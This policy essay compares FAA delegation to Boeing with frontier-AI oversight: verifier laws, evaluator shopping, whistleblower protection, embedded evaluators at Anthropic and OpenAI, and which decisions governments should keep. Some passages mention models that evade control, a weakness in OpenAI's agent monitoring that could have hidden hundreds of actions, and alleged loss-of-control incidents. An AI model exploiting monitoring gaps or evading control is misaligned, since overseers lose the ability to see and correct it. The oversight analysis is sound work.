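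California has more rules about auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how private groups can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider their technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence from the company they assess. A verifier may accept market-rate payment from that company, but not payment that depends on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, for instance over a conflict of interest or a misleading report.

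Senator McNerney's office describes his bill, SB 813, as a voluntary framework, and the bill doesn't require any developer to use a verifier. One likely incentive to use one is that a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence if somebody sues over harm from a model, though the audit doesn't settle the case. The working groups that advise on the criteria must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but their employers have an interest in criteria that are easy to meet.

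From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts audits of AI systems' compliance with California law to register with the state first. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A firm may not assign an audit to anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The audit report must also describe any important gaps in the auditor's access or evidence, a disclosure that would have been useful in several of the 2026 evaluations.

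However, registration does not test an auditor's competence. An auditor supplies its contact details, certifications, methods and a description of up to 500 words, and the state issues a number and a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Legislators also weakened a rule in an earlier draft that barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of finishing its audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply to the developer days after signing a favourable report.

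The remaining arrangements take the choice away from the developer. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI providers. This power is stronger than the FAA's veto, because the Commission can pick someone the developer would not have nominated. Until the Commission uses it, nobody will know whom it would choose or how long it would take to find them.

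The Federation of American Scientists wants the US Defense Department to use federally funded research centres as outside assessors in the NSA's review of models' hacking skills. Federal agencies would make the final decision. The centres work mainly for the government, and the candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money.

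The proposal deals well with commercial conflicts of interest but creates a political one. The centres would work for the Defense Department, which has been in a public dispute with Anthropic. A centre that found Anthropic's next model safe would contradict its sponsor. The proposal also covers only hacking, so someone else would have to assess the danger of biological weapons or of models that evade control.

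### Licensed verifiers and the problem of shopping

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and developers must pay for oversight from them. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued for a version that he compares to bank supervision, and a nonprofit called Fathom has turned it into model legislation. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises how lawmakers have applied these ideas, but it gives the case for them fairly:

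1. Legislators and agencies understand advanced models less well than the companies that build them.
2. Rules that a government fixes in advance can't keep up with the technology.
3. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition pushes them to develop better tests.
4. Therefore the government should decide which safety outcomes it wants and let licensed verifiers work out how to check them.

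The case for private verifiers is better than people who distrust private regulation may think, because verifiers could charge developers enough to pay salaries that CAISI can't. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers who report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers.

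AI Frontiers objects that the developer would typically select and pay its own verifier. Suppose there were three licensed firms: one takes eight weeks and insists on reading internal logs, another takes five, and the third takes two and accepts a summary. A developer that plans to launch next month would hire the third. The thorough firm would lose a customer without anyone lying or taking a bribe, and it might work faster the next year to compete. This competition would improve the service for developers but not for the public.

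The small number of developers makes verifiers more dependent on each one. A large accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose a difficult one. If the market for verifying advanced models consisted of the six companies that signed the White House Accord, a verifier that annoyed one of them would lose a sixth of its possible customers.

Supporters can reply that a lenient verifier risks its licence and therefore its whole business, which should worry it more than losing one client. This is a good reply if the government can recognise leniency, but catastrophes, like airliner crashes, are rare, so a careless verifier and a careful one may have identical records for years. The government would have to repeat some of the verifiers' tests itself to tell them apart. A country with regulatory markets might need fewer public testers, but it would still need some very good ones.

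Another reply is to control how verifiers are paid. SB 813 bans making a verifier's pay depend on its findings, which stops a developer from buying a particular verdict. But a verifier may still hope to be hired again, and that hope is the more likely source of leniency.

A better solution is to let developers pay for evaluations but not choose the evaluators. Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested this along with pooled industry funding, according to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. He is most confident that an explicit policy is better than drifting into dependence on the audited companies' money, and he cites financial auditing as a warning. AVERI refuses cash from the leading developers but accepts free credits for using models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. That seems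 a reasonable compromise, though a developer could still make AVERI's work harder by withdrawing the credits.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports separating payment from selection. Esther Duflo and other economists changed how some factories got their compulsory pollution audits. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of the readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment tested these changes together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve by itself. A reading of chimney smoke is also much easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a model might help someone build a weapon.

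AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. Insurers would lose their own money if they judged a developer's risks too leniently. This could work well for fairly common harms, such as break-ins by AI agents, because insurers could learn from past claims. It looks weaker for catastrophes, because insurers have no history of such disasters from which to set a price. An insurer also can't lose more than its capital, so it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs twice that amount or a hundred times as much.

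The objection about shopping therefore holds when developers choose their verifiers, as they would under most current proposals, but not against private verifiers in general, because a government could assign them. Random assignment from an approved list would prevent developers from picking friendly evaluators. It would also prevent an administration from picking hostile ones, which is a further advantage in the United States, where officials have been in open conflict with one of the largest developers.

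### How nine other industries divide the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software, radio devices and companies' annual reports. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the possible harm was severe and uncertain, where checking a company's claims was expensive, and where auditors needed sensitive information. Aviation and nuclear cybersecurity fit this pattern. Private auditors did more of the work on radio devices and annual reports, where there were many more products or companies to check and each posed less danger.

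The study turns this pattern into a procedure. A government first asks how critical an audit is. If it is critical, a public body should do the audit or appoint the auditor. The government then asks how many audits it needs and how rare the skills are, and looks for auditors who can meet that demand. It should let companies choose their own auditors only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.

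Stein and colleagues would divide audits of advanced AI by type. Public bodies would take part directly in evaluations that concern critical risks and require access to the model's internals or to sensitive information. Private auditors, under public oversight, could check a developer's management procedures, most of its security, and its scores on standard tests that need only ordinary access.

By this standard, Illinois's arrangement is sensible for what it covers, since a private firm can check whether a company followed its published plan. It would be a poor way to test whether GPT-6 Astra would attack strangers' computers, and a government institute ran that test.

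The evidence for the recommendation is weaker than the procedure suggests. The study describes who does the auditing in each industry, mostly in the United States, but does not measure how well they do it. It assumes that systems work when the auditor suits the conditions, so it can't show that publicly appointed auditors catch more problems. Its measures are also rough. For example, it judges public concern about an industry's risks by counting Google News results.

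The study counts aviation as an industry with heavy public involvement, which is awkward because manufacturers' employees make many of the findings of compliance. The label is defensible, since the FAA issues the type certificate, but the agency's heavy involvement did not mean that it understood the 737 MAX.

### What a veto over evaluators would need

A government that wants to approve AI evaluators needs a law that requires developers to undergo evaluation. Otherwise a developer whose chosen evaluator is rejected can hire no one. The EU has such a law, and the Commission can appoint the evaluators itself. Illinois requires an audit but approves no auditors, California will approve verifiers but won't require developers to hire them, and Britain does neither. If Illinois accepted only auditors from an approved list, it would have something close to the FAA's veto, though over firms rather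 than individuals. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluation by approved evaluators nationwide if Congress passed it.

Choosing evaluators also requires enough qualified people that some can be rejected, which may be harder to arrange than the law. Stein and colleagues estimate that testing a model for a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. If six companies each needed tests for four threats, and no team worked for more than one company, that would take 6 × 4 × 12 = 288 people. The true number might be much lower because teams could share the work, but Stein and colleagues also conclude that a public body in a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, who also have a lot of research to do besides testing.

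There are few private evaluators, and many already have ties to developers through free computing credits or former jobs. A strict rule on conflicts of interest could leave almost nobody to appoint, while a loose one would accomplish little. Large accounting firms have plenty of staff, and AB 1405 lets licensed accountants follow their profession's own independence rules instead of most of the law's. These firms could probably check whether a developer had followed its procedures, but few of them could have found the universal jailbreak that AISI's experts found in GPT-5.5.

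Funding is the easiest part. Both vetting the evaluators and hiring them require money. For vetting, California's Government Operations Agency estimated that a 2025 draft of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Illinois can already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law. A similar fee could go into a common fund that the state would use to pay the auditors it assigns. Developers would have little reason to object to the expense, because SB 315 makes them buy the audits anyway.

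The FAA's rule could therefore transfer to AI, but copying it exactly would be a mistake. The FAA lets companies nominate members because those members work inside the company and must know its designs. Outside evaluators of AI models don't have to come from the developer, so there is less reason to let the developer choose them. Letting the developer nominate, subject to a veto, makes more sense for embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer and need its trust every day.

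### What an institute could do without a new law

AISI and CAISI can't stop a developer from hiring a weak evaluator, but they could make a weak one easier to recognise. CAISI's tasks include helping industry write voluntary standards, so it could publish minimum qualifications for evaluators without waiting for Congress. The FAA's criteria would be a reasonable starting point, and CAISI could add rules about owning shares in developers, having recently worked for them and accepting free computing credits from them.

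A practical test would be more informative than a list of qualifications. An institute could give private evaluators several copies of an open model, some with planted flaws, and publish how many flaws each firm found and how many it wrongly reported in sound copies. A developer could still hire the firm with the worst score, but it would have to explain the choice to its customers and board. The institute would need to change the flaws each time, or firms would learn to look only for the known ones.

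The companies that signed the White House Accord could also voluntarily give CAISI a veto over their choice of auditor. Each could submit the name of its proposed auditor, publish the reply and promise not to hire anyone CAISI rejected. A board committee that meets in January could ask for this even if the company had already signed a contract. The promise would be no more enforceable than the rest of the accord, but the public would know if a developer broke it.

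An institute that rejected a developer's favourite firm might worry about losing access to the developer's next model. Published test scores would give it some protection, because it could point to a result anyone could check instead of defending a private opinion of the firm.

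## Reporting lines and protection from company pressure

A well-qualified evaluator is little use to a government if she can't safely report what she finds. As far as the House committee could tell, no unit member at Boeing told the FAA about the ten-second simulator result. Congress has since outlawed some of the pressure that keeps such people quiet, but people who test AI models still rely mostly on developers' promises for protection.

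### Two routes to the FAA

If a unit member at an aircraft maker notices that a flight-control system depends on a single sensor, she can call her FAA adviser, because federal law forbids the company to stop the two from talking. The adviser then knows which file to ask for under the FAA's right to inspect the company's files.

Or she can tell her manager, who may tell his manager, who may tell the company office that deals with the FAA. Any of them may decide the problem is too small to pass on. If three people each pass on four in five of the concerns they hear, the FAA learns of about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512), even though nobody has deliberately hidden anything. Managers are also responsible for the schedule, so a concern that would delay the aircraft is probably the least likely to reach the FAA.

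Most concerns should start inside the company, because a manager can get a drawing changed in days and the FAA's small Boeing office could not cope if a thousand unit members reported every minor defect. The direct line to the FAA is for concerns that the company doesn't act on, or that a member is afraid to raise there.

Javier de Luis, who served on the later expert panel, told Cantwell and her fellow senators about a third arrangement. Many airlines have an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which the FAA, the union and management all see the reports, and the people who file them are protected. De Luis liked it because no single person can suppress a report, and because filing one takes less courage than making a whistleblower complaint, which he called "often a career-ending move". Boeing had such an agreement with its machinists' union in Washington state, but did not have one at every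 site.

A regulator can also misuse a direct line to unit members. The panel heard that FAA employees had asked unit members they knew well about matters outside their delegated work, such as the control of suppliers. It told the FAA to stop pressing them for such information. The advice seems right, even though the information might have been useful, because engineers will say less in front of a colleague they think is informing the FAA.

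### What the law on interference covers

After the crashes, Congress added a rule against interference, 49 U.S.C. § 44742, whose text appears on FindLaw. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* shows that it was still in force in August 2026. It applies to companies that make transport-category aeroplanes, which include airliners, and forbids their supervisory employees to interfere with a unit member's delegated work. Interference means either of two things:

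- blatant or egregious statements or behaviour, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think was meant to improperly influence the member;
- duties or activities outside the ODA unit that conflict with the member's delegated work.

The second definition can apply even when nobody behaves badly. An engineer has a conflict if she must decide for the FAA whether a part is safe and must also get that part finished by Friday.

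The first definition leaves a lot out. A manager can give a troublesome engineer dull assignments, or put her near the top of the list for unpaid leave. It would be hard to call either "blatant", and harder to prove what he intended.

A supervisor who breaks the rule faces a civil penalty for each violation. The section sets no amount but refers to the general penalties for breaking aviation law. The FAA may also use its other powers against the supervisor or the company. The section doesn't give the unit member compensation or her old job back; separate whistleblower law covers those.

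A unit member must promptly report interference to an office that the company designates. That office investigates, then sends the FAA the report, its findings, what the company did in response and any mitigating factors. Congress thus chose the weaker route for complaints that are by definition about the company's own supervisors. There is a case for this, since the company can remove a bullying manager the same day and the FAA gets an investigated case instead of a bare accusation. But those benefits would remain if the member's original report also went to the FAA at the same time. Nothing in the section stops the member from also calling her FAA adviser.

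### Pay and furloughs at Boeing

Congress also ordered an expert review of companies with an ODA for large airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel met from March 2023 to February 2024 and published its conclusions in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

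By then Boeing had tried to protect its unit members. In 2021 it separated the administration of the ODA from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise members. The panel concluded that the restructuring had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but left some, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking".

The reform changed reporting lines on paper, but some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Every year Boeing audited how well each engineer did delegated work and let the supervisor who controlled the engineer's pay and career take part. Some members had noticed a change in their managers' behaviour after raising concerns about interference, or had received new assignments they hadn't asked for.

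Other Boeing employees had similar worries. A manager could end up investigating a safety report from his own part of the company. Employees doubted that Boeing's anonymous reporting system was really anonymous, and preferred to take concerns to their managers. The panel couldn't verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved those concerns. Panel member Tracy Dillinger said that 95 percent of respondents to one survey did not know who the company's chief of safety was.

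This is good evidence that retaliation remained possible and that some people thought they had suffered it, but the panel did not estimate how often it happened. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether the new protections worked, and Boeing supplied none. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before the interviews, which, if anything, would have made them more guarded.

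The rule against interference also made some engineers reluctant to discuss compliance with unit members at all, because a heated argument might look like interference. The panel wanted Boeing to make clear that unit members could still mentor their colleagues.

FAA employees described cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the unit members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. A direct reporting line to FAA staff does little good if the company can settle the matter with their managers instead. The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the oversight team before they settle a dispute.

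The FAA's administrator cut Boeing's deadline for an action plan from six months to 90 days. In September 2024, the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) announced that the agency agreed with all 53 recommendations (44 for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both) and was tracking each one. It didn't give the number completed, so it is evidence of the agency's good intentions but not that supervisors had lost their influence over members' pay.

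### Who can put pressure on an AI tester

A developer's own safety tester is the closest counterpart to a unit member. Her manager decides her pay, assignments and whether she keeps her job, and she may own shares that a successful launch would make more valuable. But she makes no findings for a government, so no law like section 44742 covers her.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public on 1 October 2026, shows what may be at stake. OpenAI says Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni shared sensitive information, including with an outside evaluation group, without following the proper procedures. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reported that the three wrote to OpenAI's board that they had acted within their responsibilities. Korbak and Balesni believe they were dismissed because of how they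 communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and denies that it dismisses people for raising concerns.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers sent. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who gives away its secrets. But Balesni also reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. If that is true, the dismissals, even if justified, would discourage people from talking to evaluators.

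Section 44742 might not have helped the three, because it covers threats and conflicting duties, and a dismissal over information rules is neither. The ban on stopping unit members from talking to the FAA is more relevant. A similar rule for AI would have to specify which outsiders testers may talk to and what they may tell them. Under such a rule, the dispute at OpenAI would have been about whether the employee had stayed within those limits.

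An embedded evaluator works inside a developer but is employed by another organisation. The developer can't cut her salary unless it is paying for her work, but it can withhold documents, keep her away from knowledgeable employees, delay her report or decline to invite her organisation back. Her own employer may then ask her to be more accommodating. If her employer also sells other services to the developer, the company itself has conflicting duties similar to those that section 44742 covers for individuals.

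Of these people, a government tester at AISI or CAISI has the most personal protection, but she is perhaps the most exposed to pressure through her institution. A developer has no say in her pay or promotion, but it can stop sending models to the institute or complain to her director or a minister. Her boss might then politely ask her to soften a paragraph. METR's investigators admitted that the thought of future invitations had affected how they worded their report on OpenAI. A law against harassment would not prevent this kind of influence, because it involves no harassment.

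The panel's advice to the FAA fits better. AISI could require its managers to consult the testers in writing before changing a finding that a developer has disputed, and to keep the original wording on file. CAISI could do the same, but its official tasks also include helping the industry whose models it tests, and no internal rule would remove that conflict.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

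On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wrote that the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one developer from simultaneously working at another. Anthropic replied that the article did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and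 OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of evaluators' reports.

The worry about trade secrets is reasonable, since an evaluator who understands how a company trains its models knows something its rivals would pay for. But constantly observing evaluators is a bad remedy, because an employee with doubts about a launch is unlikely to mention them to an evaluator while a colleague is listening.

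On 15 October Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that was much closer to what Amodei had promised. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors in large banks.

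Only METR has these terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms of four arrangements, including an earlier pilot at OpenAI.

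| Evaluator | Team and period | Access to employees | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | One researcher each, three weeks in July and August | Some technical staff | Broad summary only, with redactions they could not disclose |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced in October | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto on findings; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
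| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI may have confidential evidence removed, but not just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks from early December | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI may request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

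Under its terms, Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This keeps Apollo from publishing rumours as fact. But when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm something, OpenAI learns that somebody has talked, and with a short list of authorised employees it may not be hard to guess who. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story republished by HeadTopics, reports that if an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, its evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An aircraft maker that imposed this condition on talks between its unit members and the FAA would probably be breaking the law.

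In the same story, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, where employees discuss problems. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. He also noticed that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That gap matters most for the people discussed here, because such a check might uncover pressure on a tester to skip a promised test.

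Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The criticism is fair about access but gives too little credit for some other terms. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will publish every request for more access and whether OpenAI granted it. Transluce can also take a dispute past OpenAI's executives to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full, unredacted report. An ODA unit member would find a similar way around her managers useful, even though the committee is part of the same organisation.

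Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays Faculty, Accenture's AI business, directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that standard, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Its staff may be honest, but an unfavorable report on Anthropic could cost Accenture far more than the evaluation fee.

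OpenAI screens Transluce's staff in advance for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but Transluce's published terms don't specify whether OpenAI could later remove one of them or end the pilot early. An evaluator who could lose access as soon as she finds something isn't very independent, even if she can publish anything she likes.

It is too early to judge most of these arrangements by results. Apollo's four months can't end before mid-March 2027. But the summer pilot did produce useful findings. In October, Soni and Mehraj reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they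 had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a summary.

### Whistleblower law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some employees of AI developers a right that resembles the unit member's reporting line to the FAA. A developer of advanced models may not punish covered employees for taking certain concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to act, and it may not use contracts to stop them from doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

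This is better than section 44742 in one way, since the employee can take her complaint straight to the government. The attorney general may well want to hear from her. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents involving a loss of control.

But the protection is narrow. SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who finds a problem has to rely on general whistleblower law. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A tester whose manager is rushing her may not be able to link the rushing to harm on that scale. The Act also doesn't list private evaluators among the people she may tell. It might have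 applied to the dispute over OpenAI's three researchers if it had been written with METR in mind, but as written it doesn't clearly cover their communications with an outside group.

Embedded evaluators from METR or Apollo get little protection from SB 53 because they are not the developer's employees. The EU's AI Act goes further by extending the Union's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects contractors as well as employees and lets them report directly to a public authority. This protection still depends on there being a breach to report, and a developer can narrow an evaluator's access without breaching anything.

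### What a contract can fix

Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that developers can give up a veto over publication without waiting for a legislature. An institute or a private evaluator could ask for the following terms in its next agreement:

1. The developer may remove an evaluator or end the work early only for reasons listed in advance, and must give the reason in writing. The evaluator may publish it.
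2. Any employee may speak to the evaluators in private, and the developer will not ask who did.
3. The developer may redact trade secrets but not conclusions, and the evaluator may state publicly that a redaction weakens the evidence.
4. The evaluator may take a dispute to a board committee that does not report to the chief executive.
5. The two sides agree the payment, if there is any, before the work starts, and it doesn't depend on the findings or on a renewal.

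The most valuable addition for AISI would be a clause requiring developers to give 90 days' notice, and a reason, before they stop providing models. A developer could then not respond to a critical report by quietly leaving AISI out of the next launch. The clause would not have prevented the September 2026 interruption, which the White House caused, but it would have made the reason public sooner. Developers might refuse the clause, but ministers would then have some idea of how secure their access is.

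A contract works less well for the developer's own staff. If a developer promises METR that employees may speak freely, it is up to METR to enforce that promise, and METR may not want to sue a company whose offices it works in. An employee fired for speaking might struggle to enforce a promise made to someone else. She needs a statute that gives her her own legal claim and overrides any confidentiality agreement she has signed. A statute is also the only way to penalize a supervisor who threatens her, or to require a developer to keep cooperating with an institute it has come to dislike.

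Legislators who want to adapt section 44742 for AI should keep the part about conflicting duties and change most of the rest. The ban should cover pay, furloughs and assignments as well as threats, because the panel found that Boeing could still use these to put pressure on staff after threats became illegal. It should also cover dismissal, and bind the company as well as its supervisors. The tester's report should go to a government office on the day she writes it, and the company should be free to add its own account afterwards.

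## Which decisions a government would keep for itself

A tester's report of a dangerous fault can delay a launch only if someone in the government office that receives it has a decision to make. No government could sensibly make every decision about an advanced model, and the FAA doesn't try to do so for aircraft. An AI institute could learn from how the FAA chooses its retained items, the findings it keeps for itself, including from its bad choices.

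### How the FAA decides what to delegate

Some decisions always stay with the FAA. For example, a designee may not exempt a company from a rule or write special conditions, the criteria the FAA sets when a new design has a feature that existing standards don't cover. The FAA decides whether to delegate most other findings by considering how dangerous a mistake would be and how much it trusts the company's own checks. It can change what it delegates during a project, and on large projects it typically delegates more as the work goes on.

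Fierce Electronics reports in *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* that by 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 percent of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS. According to a statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, the FAA could have retained any item it wanted.

The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. This is a problem for any system that delegates according to risk, because an agency that misunderstands a feature will misjudge whether it can safely delegate the review of that feature.

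In 2018 Congress directed the FAA to make full use of its power to delegate, but it repealed that instruction in December 2020, after the crashes (Elias 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The 2020 law also limited what the FAA may delegate.

### The test in 49 U.S.C. 44702(d)

The current text is in the U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates*. The FAA may let a qualified private person do the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, and even issue the certificate. The limit applies to "critical" design features of transport-category aeroplanes. Before it delegates a finding of compliance on an airliner, or the review of a system safety assessment, the FAA has to answer three questions:

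1. **Could the feature's failure be catastrophic or hazardous, either alone or in combination with other failures?** The FAA defines both terms. If the answer is no, the limit doesn't apply.
2. **Is the matter a routine task?** If the FAA determines that it is, it may delegate it.
3. **Has the FAA reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human factors?** These include assumptions about how quickly a pilot will recognise a fault and what the pilot will do next. Until the FAA has validated them, it may not delegate.

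The law is weaker than it sounds, because the FAA may delegate everything once it has validated the assumptions. It also lets the FAA decide what is routine.

MCAS would have met the definition of a critical feature, so the FAA would have had to validate the four-second assumption. It might have done so using its own guidance, without learning of Boeing's ten-second simulator result. Another part of the 2020 law better addresses that gap by making the FAA require manufacturers of large airliners to submit safety-critical information even about work the agency has delegated, according to FAA's *N 8110.120*.

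The FAA's review of a later version, the 737 MAX 7, shows how a company might get around the limit. Boeing had asserted that some catastrophic hazards, the most severe category, "do not contain human factors assumptions". If the FAA had accepted this, it would have had no such assumptions to validate for those hazards. Instead, in October 2022, it told Boeing to reassess some of these assertions and said it could not finish some reviews because of missing and incomplete information, Reuters reported.

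This kind of scrutiny takes time. In mid-September 2022, the FAA had accepted just under 10 percent of the MAX 7's safety assessments, and another 70 percent were being reviewed or revised, according to Deccan Herald's *FAA says Boeing has not completed work needed for 737 MAX 7*. Boeing wanted approval by December. The figures don't show how much of the delay the FAA caused, since Boeing had not yet submitted some assessments and had left gaps in others.

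### Taking a decision back from Boeing

The FAA can take back a whole delegation or reconsider a single decision by a designee. If it finds the decision unreasonable or unwarranted, the FAA must change or reverse it.

The clearest example is the airworthiness certificate, which every finished aircraft needs to confirm that it is safe to operate. Boeing's ODA unit used to issue these certificates for the FAA. The FAA took the job back for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems. It left the rest of Boeing's ODA in place and renewed it for three years in May 2025.

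In August 2023, FAA officials began to consider returning the authority to Boeing. The inspector general later urged the agency to set "specific and measurable criteria" for Boeing to meet first, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee, and the FAA agreed to set them by 30 September 2025.

The partial return began on 29 September, one day before that deadline, when Boeing and the FAA started issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA (2026) then returned the authority for all aircraft of both types from 20 July 2026. It said that over eight months, production quality had been comparable whether Boeing or FAA staff issued the certificates. It promised to continue its inspections and audits, and to spend more of its inspectors' time on earlier stages of production.

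Alternating weeks was a good idea because it let the FAA compare Boeing's checks with its own on the same production lines. But Boeing knew whose week it was, and similar results could mean both sets of inspectors missed the same defects. Neither FAA announcement gives the number of defects found or the criteria Boeing had to meet, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the test was.

Taking a decision back also doesn't ensure that a regulator will make it well. In October 2024, when the FAA was issuing every airworthiness certificate for both types, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the agency's ways of finding and fixing Boeing's production problems were not effective. An inspector who certifies a finished aircraft can't see much of how it was built.

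### Which AI decisions to retain

Aviation suggests four tests for whether a government should keep a decision:

- **Severity:** a wrong answer could cause severe harm. This is the main condition in section 44702(d).
- **Novelty:** past experience is a poor guide to the answer.
- **Company interest:** the company would gain a lot from one answer, as Boeing did from describing MCAS as a minor addition.
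- **Ability to check:** government staff can find out whether the answer is right.

A government has more reason to keep a decision for itself when the possible harm is severe, the question is new, or the company has a stake in the answer. But its decision is useful only if it can check the evidence behind it. The table applies these tests to five decisions about an advanced model.

| Decision | Severe harm if wrong? | Novel? | Strong company interest? | Can government check? | What to do |
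|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model dangerously good at hacking? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fairly well | Retain |
| Would it help someone make a biological weapon? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Retain the judgment, share the testing |
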